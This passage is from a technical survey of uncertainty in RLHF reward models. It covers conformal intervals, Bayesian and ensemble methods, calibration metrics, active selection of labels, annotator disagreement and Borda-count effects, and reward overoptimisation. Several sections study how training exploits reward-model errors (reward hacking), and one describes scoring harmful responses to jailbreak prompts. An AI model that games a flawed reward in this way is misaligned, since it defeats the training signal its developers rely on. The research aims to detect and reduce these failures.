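Predicted quantiles can be too close together, so Pan and colleagues adjust them with conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out data, here 20% of the training data. Suppose the quantiles divide the possible ratings for each response into 20 bins, each with a predicted probability of 5%. For each held-out response, the method counts how many neighbouring bins the interval must include to contain the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of that many bins. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, it takes the 900th smallest count. That count would be about 18 if the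 quantiles were exact. If it is 19, the interval for every new response includes 19 bins.

The resulting intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average if the new responses come from the same source as the held-out ones. This average can hide poor coverage of rare cases. For example, if 10% of responses are unusual and the intervals contain only 45% of their ratings, overall coverage is still 90% when the intervals contain 95% of the ratings for the other responses. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also approaches 90% for individual responses, but only with unlimited held-out data, accurate quantiles and ratings that cluster around a single peak.

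Pan and colleagues interpret a wide interval as a sign that the model is unsure of its prediction. But for familiar responses, the width mostly measures how much the ratings vary, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Conformal adjustment accounts for the model's average error on data like the training data, but it doesn't detect when a response is unlike anything in that data. Training a language model against the rewards produces such responses, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable. They report experiments on how well the model predicts ratings and leave tests in online training to future work.

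### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to represent both kinds of uncertainty in one model. Their reward is a sum over 1,024 factors:

reward = Σ (strength of the factor in this response × weight of the factor in all responses)

The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the priors favour values near zero, so a few factors should account for most of a reward. A factor might correspond to a polite refusal or an incomplete answer. A factor whose shared weight is close to zero has almost no effect on any reward.

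Each factor's strength and weight have probability distributions instead of single values. Duan and colleagues treat the spread in the strengths as aleatoric uncertainty about a particular response, and the spread in the shared weights as epistemic uncertainty about what people value. Suppose one factor has a strength of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its contribution to the reward has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.42, of which 0.16 comes from uncertainty about the shared weight and should shrink with more comparisons.

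To fit the model, Duan and colleagues use variational inference, which chooses the closest match to the posterior from a family of simpler distributions. They use the Weibull family, whose members are always positive and easy to sample. For each response, the language model outputs the two settings of a Weibull distribution for each factor's strength. Each shared weight has a Weibull distribution of its own. Training maximises:

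average fit to the comparisons − η × (distance of the strengths from their prior + distance of the weights from their prior)

Sampling strengths and weights repeatedly from the fitted distributions gives a mean reward and a spread.

In Duan and colleagues' tests, η worked best at 0.00001. A small value is reasonable for the shared weights, because the first term is an average and the prior on those weights should count only once over the whole dataset. But each response has its own strengths, and a standard Bayesian calculation would give their prior much more influence. With η this small, the spread of the strengths isn't an ordinary posterior, so someone would have to test whether its size is right. Duan and colleagues mainly report accuracy and the results of training language models on the rewards, neither of which shows whether the uncertainty is calibrated.

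### Storage and computing costs

The table lists the estimated resources each method needs for a reward model with 8 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The ensemble of whole models has five members, and the other sizes follow the published versions.

| Method | Extra numbers stored | Language-model runs per response | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole models | 32 billion | 5 | Epistemic |
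| 20 small heads | 11 million | 1 | Epistemic, for the head only |
| 8 adapters | About 340 million | 8 | Epistemic |
| Dropout with DPO | 8 billion | 2 | Epistemic, but depends on the dropout rate |
| Laplace on a linear head | 17 million | 1 | Epistemic, for the head only |
| Variance head | About 4,000 | 1 | Aleatoric |
| Quantiles | About 1 million | 1 | Mostly aleatoric |
| Non-negative factors | About 8 million | 1 | Both |

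Dropout needs a second run and a second set of weights because the DPO reward compares the trained model with the original.

The number of runs usually matters more than storage, because training a language model can involve scoring millions of responses. With eight adapters, scoring a million responses would take eight million runs. *RewardUQ* tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion weights because of the computing required, but tested small heads and Laplace on models of up to 32 billion. Duan and colleagues report that the factor model increased training time on an 8-billion-weight model only from 11.70 to 11.86 hours.

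## How well reward uncertainty performs when tested

A reward model's uncertainty estimates can be wrong, as can its rewards. To be useful, the predicted probabilities should match how often people make each choice, and the uncertainty should be higher on comparisons the model gets wrong. A model with accurate probabilities overall can still be nearly as uncertain on its correct predictions as on its mistakes. The uncertainty should also help developers decide which comparisons to pay people to label next.

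### Calibration and confident mistakes

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and calculates:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Suppose a model makes 700 predictions with an average confidence of 60%, and people choose the predicted response 62% of the time. It makes another 300 with an average confidence of 90%, and people choose the predicted response 78% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 0.05.

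*RewardUQ* counts each comparison in both orders, so a useless model that always predicts 50% has a perfect ECE of zero. A similar measure for the upper and lower bounds counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so very wide bounds also score perfectly.

It is harder for a model to score well with vague predictions when its confident-and-wrong rate is read alongside its confident-and-right rate. A prediction is confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. The confident-and-wrong rate is the share of all comparisons in which the model confidently ranks the rejected response higher. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 500 of them confidently, and 200 wrong, 40 of them confidently. Its confident-and-right rate is 50% and its confident-and-wrong rate is 4%. If it were never confident, both rates would be zero.

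*RewardUQ* combines the two rates into a ranking score:

score = confident-and-right rate / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − confident-and-wrong rate / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Here a is the model's accuracy. The model in the example scores 0.48, while a model with 90% accuracy that is confident about everything would score 0.62. The ranking score therefore mixes the quality of the uncertainty with accuracy. The researchers did limit calibration error when they tuned each method, which would exclude some overconfident models.

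### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, a study from ETH Zurich, tested four methods: the ensemble of small heads, the ensemble of adapters, dropout with DPO, and the Laplace approximation on a linear head (which the paper calls a Bayesian linear head). The researchers trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

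They started from two families of language models. One was Qwen 3, a general-purpose family, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other was Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when they started from Skywork than from ordinary Qwen 3. With ordinary Qwen 3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which train the language model itself.

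Part of Skywork's advantage presumably comes from training on roughly 100 to 400 times as many comparisons as the three datasets contain. Skywork raised accuracy as well as the confident-and-right rate, so better uncertainty alone doesn't explain its higher ranking scores. The Bayesian head's formula counts only the new comparisons, so its uncertainty leaves out any errors the language model learned from the earlier 26 million.

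Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. The researchers attribute this to greater overconfidence in larger models. As size increased, the confident-and-wrong rate fell more slowly than the confident-and-right rate rose. That fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the confident-and-wrong rate normally starts much smaller and has less room to change. Smaller models made more predictions near 50%, and their firm predictions were also slightly overconfident. The clearest failure at large scale was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, where the error in the bounds rose sharply.

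Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10 across the experiments. This is a loose standard, since an ECE of 0.10 means that predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies by 10 percentage points on average. The researchers did not train any language models against these rewards, so that they could measure the uncertainty separately from the effects of training settings. A high ranking score is therefore not evidence that a method prevents overoptimisation.

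### An earlier negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that well-calibrated reward models can still estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly. They trained ensembles of complete reward models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters each, on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated.

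Gleave and Irving tested whether the members disagreed more where the ensemble was wrong. This required knowing the true preference probabilities, so they trained one reward model on all the human data and used it to generate artificial labels for the ensembles. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, when disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

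Calibration can't detect this weakness because it averages over many comparisons. Suppose an ensemble predicts 70% for 1,000 comparisons, but the true probability is 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated, even though every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. If its members all predict 70%, measuring their disagreement won't reveal the errors either.

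Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, an approach that greatly reduces the number of labels needed. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, and thought that ensembles of thousands of members might also work.

Later researchers mostly kept the shared model. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained ten small heads on one frozen language model, so their ensemble shared even more than the earlier ones. They tested its uncertainty by measuring how well it predicted several choices jointly. If half the heads give response A a 90% chance of winning each of two comparisons, and the other half give it 10%, the average for each comparison is 50%. But because the ensemble treats the two outcomes as linked, it gives A a 41% chance of winning both, compared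 with 25% from a point estimate of 50%.

In the experiment, the ensemble and an ordinary reward model predicted single choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates can therefore be useful even when its members share pretraining, although the shared pretraining may still limit their quality.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

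Active learning uses the current model to choose which comparisons people should label next. An obvious strategy is to choose those with predictions closest to 50%. But if people really are evenly divided over two responses, one more vote teaches the model very little. A better target is the comparison with the greatest expected information about the model's parameters:

expected information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

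Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The second term removes the aleatoric part.

| Predictions by ensemble members | Average prediction | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Half 95%, half 65% | 80% | 0.11 bits |
| All 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

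A comparison with an average prediction of 80% can therefore be more informative than one at 50%. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing which comparisons to label: those with predictions closest to 50%, those with the most disagreement between ensemble members, and those containing the summary that a randomly chosen member rated highest. With up to 4,096 labels, none did significantly better than random choice. They mainly blamed poor uncertainty estimates, but noted that the available comparisons might all have been about equally informative.

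*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) offers a further explanation. Developers send comparisons to labellers in batches, but the formula scores each comparison as if it were the only one in the batch. If a model is uncertain about one prompt, several pairs of responses to that prompt may score highly, even though labelling one pair would make labels for the others less useful. The Reddit data contain about 93,000 training comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts. When Melo and colleagues chose batches by expected information alone, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

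Their method adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen:

score = expected information + β × diversity of the chosen prompts

The language model's embeddings determine how similar two prompts are, so the diversity term doesn't depend on any preference labels. On Reddit posts, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict equally well, while expected information alone again didn't help. The reduction was about the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. When the researchers tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles, the reduction was 68%. All the labels came from people, which makes this some of the most convincing evidence for active learning.

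### Larger savings from simulated feedback

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a much larger reduction in comparisons when they used new responses instead of a fixed pool. A language model generated 100 candidates for each prompt. Their best strategy, double Thompson sampling, picks a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different response. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. This strategy needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that random choice reached with 30,000.

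The best strategy based only on point estimates needed considerably more comparisons than double Thompson sampling, so using the uncertainty helped. How the developer used it also mattered. Choosing the pair whose predicted preference varied most between heads worked very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels on responses that earlier feedback had shown to be poor.

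A larger reward model supplied all the labels in this experiment and also evaluated the results. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumed. People's choices don't follow that model exactly, so the saving could be smaller with real labellers.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tested the Laplace approximation on a very small language model, with another reward model providing the labels instead of people. With 1,400 labels, their best setting predicted 59.7% of choices correctly, compared with 56.1% when comparisons were selected at random, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. Accuracy with random selection fell slightly despite more than twice as many labels, which suggests the results are quite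 noisy. They also picked the best of five settings after seeing the test results, which exaggerates the advantage, although all five beat random selection in both experiments.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble of small heads to select two of the answers, and asked another language model which was better. It matched or beat the results of standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Generating 30 answers per prompt also takes computation, which the number of labels doesn't include.

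Their best strategies chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and did better than choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Yet under the formula above, a comparison whose outcome every head predicts with 95% probability is expected to provide no information. The most informative labels for estimating rewards may therefore not be the most useful for training.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard training on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving with a million labels. Their method also updates the language model as labels arrive and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to the uncertainty estimates alone.

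Theoretical guarantees are improving too. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels needed based on how difficult the particular problem is, whereas earlier bounds mostly covered the worst case. But methods based on experimental design often approximate the reward model locally by a simpler function. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, researchers haven't fully studied how good those approximations are.

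Active learning deliberately selects unrepresentative comparisons, so a developer who uses it should measure calibration on a separate random sample. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration for five methods under random and active selection, but on control tasks rather than language tasks.

### Calibration away from the training data

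Reliable uncertainty estimates matter most when a reward model scores the unfamiliar responses that a language model produces as it trains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the newly trained language model's responses.

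An ordinary calibration test can easily miss this gap. Suppose 5% of test responses use an unusual style, and the reward model gives each of them a 90% chance of winning, but people choose them only 50% of the time. If every other prediction is perfectly calibrated, the ECE is only 0.02. If training then makes the language model use that style in half its responses, the ECE rises to 0.20, although the reward model hasn't changed.

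Existing tests cover fairly mild changes in the data. Gleave and Irving tested their models on news articles as well as Reddit posts and found reasonable calibration on both. But their 417-million-parameter models were about as accurate on news (61.4%) as on Reddit (61.8%), so the change seems to have made the task little harder. RewardBench also differs from the datasets in *RewardUQ*, but nobody had optimised its responses to get high rewards from the models under test.

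Other changes of dataset cause more trouble. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones. The strong models seemed to do well on data like their training data but failed to transfer to other preference datasets. A penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal representations improved transfer. But if Gleave and Irving are right about shared pretraining, applying this penalty to every member of an ensemble could make the members disagree less when they are all wrong, because it keeps them close to the same pretrained model.

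Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues and the *RewardUQ* researchers all tested their reward models on existing sets of responses. To measure calibration as training changes the language model's responses, developers would have to collect new human labels on those responses at several stages of training, including the responses with the highest rewards, where errors are likely to be largest.

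## When the people giving feedback disagree

Collecting more labels makes a reward estimate more precise without resolving disagreement among labelers. Suppose 10,000 people each compare the same two responses once, and 70% choose A. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.04. The developer now knows the average preference precisely but can't tell from the reward gap why 3,000 people chose B.

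### Three causes of a split vote

Suppose 70% of labels favour response A over response B. Some people may have labelled carelessly. If everyone prefers A but 60% of the labels are random clicks, A gets 40% of the vote from careful labels and another 30% by chance. Alternatively, everyone may have only a slight preference for A and choose it 70% of the time. Or people may have different values, so that 70% of them always choose A and 30% always choose B. A single fitted reward is the same in all three cases, although the developer should respond to them differently.

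Asking the same people again helps to separate the causes. The table shows how often two labels would disagree, depending on who gave them.

| Cause of the 70% vote | Two different people | One person asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of all labels are random clicks | 42% | 42% |
| Everyone slightly prefers A | 42% | 42% |
| 60% of people always click at random, the rest choose A | 42% | 30% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% |

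Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the difference between the two columns measures lasting disagreement. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and each person's answers are averaged over many repeats, the variance of those averages across people is exactly twice the difference, or 0.84 in the last row. With one anonymous forced choice per person, a 70% vote is compatible with any variance from 0 to 0.84. Anywhere from 0% to 60% of the answers could also come from people who saw a tie or would have refused to choose, if such people pick at random. Giving people an option to abstain reveals that share directly.

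The third row shows that lasting disagreement isn't always about values, since some people may be more careful than others. Developers can check for this by using comparisons that have an obvious answer or by looking at each person's record over many comparisons.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and real repeated labels are scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The Wilson interval is 57% to 77%, but it should be wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. Consistency was low where people had first called one response "slightly better", which suggests they were nearly indifferent, and the researchers left those comparisons out when they tested models. *RLHF May Not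 Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no underlying preference.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as their income, their mood or the instructions they received. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of winning a comparison against another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any reward. Fitting stops when each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so the options that win most often get the highest rewards.

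The Borda count can rank options differently from average benefit. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and the developer asks users whether the chatbot should mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from the irrelevant advice, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 3.2 points, but 80% of users vote against it, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.4 lower than for leaving it out.

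If low-income students gained only 2 points, the average benefit would be −0.4, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard fitting recovers it in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option.

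With three options, the Borda count can also go against a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. On average against the other two options, A wins 60% of comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of people rank A first. The fitted rewards predict that 58% would choose B over A, when only 40% would. Without C in the dataset, A would come first, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, adds that this is harder to analyse for language models than for elections, because the set of possible responses is vast and the model changes as the developer collects data.

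People can also exploit the Borda count. If the 60% who prefer A falsely ranked B last, A would get the highest reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count, so training without an explicit reward score doesn't avoid the problem.

### A distribution of rewards for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to fit a distribution of rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, like the variance heads described earlier, and the other predicts probabilities for a set of evenly spaced rewards. In the first version, the chance of preferring A is:

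P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread is aleatoric uncertainty, caused by differences in hidden context.

They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model isn't told which instruction applied, so the instruction is hidden context. The researchers then took jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

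| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced rewards | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced rewards, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

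The risk-averse versions score a response by the 1% quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt tends to have a wide distribution, because it is good by one instruction and bad by the other, so its 1% quantile is low. All of the improvement comes from this rule, since the new models did worse than the standard one when they used the mean. The researchers compared scores on prepared responses and didn't train a language model on the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how often a trained chatbot would give the harmful answer.

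The distributions also helped detect the hidden context. In the mean-and-variance model, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a sign that a dataset mixes different standards.

Scoring by a low quantile is sensible when the disagreement is about harm. But it penalises any response that people value very differently, including one that most people find slightly annoying and a few need badly.

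Comparisons alone also can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this by adding the probabilities that a single response exceeds a lower and a higher quality threshold. If 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, a bell curve must have its mean at the higher threshold and a standard deviation equal to the distance between the two.

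### Intervals that allow for unreliable annotators

Another approach is to model the people as well as the responses. The simplest model gives each person a reliability s that multiplies the reward gap:

P(person prefers A) = sigmoid( s × (r(A) − r(B)) )

When A's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, a person with a reliability of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and a person with a reliability of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A person with a reliability of 0 chooses at random, and a person with a reliability of −1 chooses A 27% of the time.

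In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derive confidence intervals for rewards under this model. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and reliability is a weighted sum of known traits of the person, such as age and education. They fix part of the reliability formula in advance, because otherwise doubling every reward and halving every reliability would fit the data equally well. They also assume independent comparisons, enough variety in both people and responses, and only a weak interaction between the two sets of weights.

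Their algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and updating the reliability weights. If it starts close enough to the true values, the errors approach a bell curve as the numbers of comparisons and updates grow. The 95% interval for a response with features z is then:

estimated reward ± 1.96 × √( zᵀJ⁻¹z / n ), where J = I_rr − I_rs × I_ss⁻¹ × I_sr

I_rr is the average information that a comparison provides about the reward weights, I_ss is the information about the reliability weights, and I_rs and I_sr are the overlap between them. Subtracting the overlap widens the interval, as it should, because a nearly even vote could come from a small reward gap or from unreliable people.

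In simulations with three reward weights, the 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time, and about 95% of the time with 600 comparisons. The simulated data came from the same model that Liu and colleagues fitted, so these results don't show how well the intervals work when people's feedback doesn't follow that model.

They then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from many countries. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so they counted the comparison as a tie. They also chose among several candidate responses by picking the one whose interval had the highest lower end. A separate reward model scored these choices higher than choices based on the point estimate in 17 of 20 settings, though never by more than about 3%.

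The intervals for the effects of people's traits look too narrow. For example, the estimated effect of being 55 to 64 years old was 0.283, with an interval of 0.277 to 0.289. Participants supplied an average of about 28 comparisons each, and the method treats all the comparisons as independent. This exaggerates how much information the data contain, just as treating several runs of one prompt as independent does.

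More fundamentally, this model assumes that everyone shares one reward and differs only in how consistently they follow it. If 30% of people really prefer B, the model has to treat them as unreliable, and Liu and colleagues describe people with zero or negative reliability as non-expert or even adversarial. Even an interval with perfect coverage under the model would then describe a shared reward that doesn't exist. Giving each person a single reliability can also be wrong, because a careful person may be consistent on some kinds of prompt and not on others, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

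### Differences between individuals and groups

People also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's ratings out of 100 as a straight line:

rating = slope × reward + offset + error

A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses only the middle of the scale has a low slope. Raj applies partial pooling to the slopes and offsets. If the variance of slopes between people is 4, and the sampling variance of one person's estimated slope is 12, that estimate gets a weight of 4/(4 + 12), or a quarter.

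A single line for all 1,394 PRISM participants predicted new ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced this to 23.7, and partial pooling to 23.3. Much of the improvement came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj scrambled the rewards, so the method mostly learns who gives high ratings. The method didn't change how often the reward model picked the preferred response (68.3%), because a rising line never reverses the order of two responses. Raj also tested whether six traits, including age and education, explained the differences between people's lines. The only clear effect was that of gender on the offset, which explained 1.8% of the variation. This is a further reason to doubt that demographic traits can stand in for individual differences, although Raj measured something different from Liu and colleagues.

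Neither method can represent groups who want opposite things. To represent them, a model needs latent types, which are unobserved kinds of preference inferred from each person's choices. Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers, 30% prefer concise ones, and everyone chooses their preferred style 90% of the time. If a new person chooses a concise answer, the probability that they belong to the concise group rises from 30% to 79%. After three in a row, it is 99.7%.

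Variational preference learning makes this kind of update without a list of types. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to turn several of a person's choices into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. The reward model takes the response and a sample from that distribution as inputs, so it can reward the same response differently for different people. Training uses variational inference, as in Duan and colleagues' factor model.

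Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two artificial users, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest. With GPT-2 as the language model, it predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a standard reward model and 49.6% for distributional preference learning. But they had removed the comparisons on which the two users agreed, so a reward model that had no information about who was choosing could hardly beat chance. With four users, who sometimes agreed, the new method predicted 61.5% of choices correctly and the standard model 53.5%. In a simulated control task, choosing the most informative questions for each person halved the number of questions needed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also infers a new person's rewards from a few of their comparisons.

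All methods that sort people into types by their preferences need several choices from the same person. Suppose 70% of people choose the detailed answer on each of two prompts. If 70% of people always choose it and the rest never do, 70% choose it both times. If everyone independently has a 70% chance of choosing it each time, only 49% do. A dataset of any size with one comparison per person shows 70% on each prompt in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two responses can't identify the types and that rankings of three or more are necessary. A ranking of three contains three linked comparisons from one person, so it provides some of the same information as repeated questions.

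Many developers discard the information needed to tell which answers came from the same person. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found few preference datasets that keep each annotator's labels. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, contains only combined scores and does not identify the annotators.

### Whose preferences to follow

Suppose repeated labels show that the 30% who chose B really want something different. A developer could still train on the average, since one model often has to serve everyone. This can work well for broad comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but produced the same ranking of six models. But with ten models, disagreement of that size would change the ranking 86% of the time. Training on comparisons also yields the Borda count rather than average benefit. To estimate average benefit, the developer would have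 to ask how strongly people feel and decide whether 20 points for one person are worth the same as 20 points for another.

Personalisation avoids much of this problem when a response affects only the person who asked for it, as when some users prefer detailed answers and others prefer concise ones. It is a bad solution when other people bear the consequences. A user who wants help with a cyberattack shouldn't get it just because a reward model has correctly inferred their preferences.

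When people disagree about which response is better, some researchers treat the choice as a collective decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every way of training on preferences amounts to a voting rule, whether or not the developer chose it deliberately. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work which found that majority voting among annotators can under-represent some social groups. Treating the choice as a collective decision seems right for responses that affect other people, because better estimates of people's preferences don't remove the conflict between them. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B. If the model always gives A, the same 30% are disappointed every time. If it gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, an average of 42% are disappointed, but everyone sometimes gets the response they prefer. Even a posterior distribution that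 estimates both percentages very precisely doesn't show which policy is fairer.

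## Training a model against an uncertain reward

Training a language model against a reward model reinforces good responses, but also responses that the reward model scores too highly. As these overrated responses become more common, rewards rise but the responses do not get better, which is called overoptimisation.

### Proxy and gold rewards

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

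One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's responses. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

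best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

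Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty during training, so that the objective becomes:

average reward − b × KL divergence from the original model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

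Random error explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy reward is worth this much gold reward on average:

variance of gold rewards / (variance of gold rewards + variance of noise)

If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, a response that scores 3 points above average has an expected true reward only 1.5 points above average. The fraction of the gain that is real is never negative, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. The gold score did fall, so the proxies must have had other errors too, perhaps larger ones on responses unlike their training data.

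The experiment could also understate the problem because the gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 design. A fault they shared, such as overrating long answers, would raise both scores without widening the gap between them.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

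gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, a model with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't help find a response much better than the best of those.

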